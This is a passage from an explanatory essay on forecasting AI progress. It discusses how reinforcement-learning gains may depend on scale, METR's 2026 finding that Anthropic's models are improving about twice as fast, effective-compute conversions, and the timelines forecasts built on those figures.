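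The benefit of reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because it relies on the model sometimes succeeding. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has about a 6% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, compared with 96% for a model that solves it in 5% of attempts. Tillman also cites evidence that small models stop improving at a much lower level, and thinks strong scale dependence is likely, but says no study has measured how the multiplier changes with compute.

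Such a study would be difficult. Reinforcement learning comes after several other training stages, so the result depends on how researchers carried out each one. Reinforcement learning may also help most on tasks unlike those in training, and there is no agreed way to measure that benefit. The only yearly rate Ho found for post-training as a whole was 3×, an informal estimate from Anthropic with no published reasoning.

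### How forecasters used these rates in late 2026

The two most prominent assessments of November 2026 rely mainly on evidence other than loss multipliers. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them.

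The main public measurement is the trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

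METR also saw internal pre-training and reinforcement-learning metrics, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from the redactions that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but outsiders can't use the hidden metrics to check how much compute better methods saved.

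Converting METR's result into effective compute shows how different the two measures are. If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the index's rate of increase means that effective compute grows 144× a year instead of 12×. With compute still growing 4× a year, methods would have to improve 36× a year, more than any central estimate described earlier. Methods may have improved that much, but reinforcement learning or closer attention to benchmark tasks may also have raised the index without a corresponding saving in pre-training.

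In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) build on METR's assessment and infer that AI has progressed 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's figures support this, since 80% of the extra 0.9 in the index trend is about 0.7. Even with its most aggressive settings, their previous model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

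They compare several extrapolations, including employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, and the capabilities index. They also run their full forecasting model and keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The median arrival date in these futures is February 2027. Also requiring that AI's speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May 2026 makes the forecast later.

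*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes how the full model sets the effective compute needed to automate coding. The original version used METR's time horizons, and the newer options use revenue or how much AI speeds up software engineers. The model therefore infers the requirement from observed performance instead of measuring how much compute new methods save.

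Fitting a forecast to past performance makes an error in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress less serious, as long as past trends continue. A forecaster who overestimates growth in effective compute will then also overestimate how much effective compute a given capability requires, and the two errors largely cancel in the predicted date. They no longer cancel if growth in compute slows or AI takes over the research, because the forecast then depends on how much progress comes from compute and how much comes from research.

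METR's assessment doesn't settle that question. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the roughly twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would block progress. The speed-up leaves open whether much of the progress depends on ever larger training runs, though Davidson counts METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks as some evidence against this. It also happened while companies were still adding compute, so it can't show how fast progress would be if they stopped.
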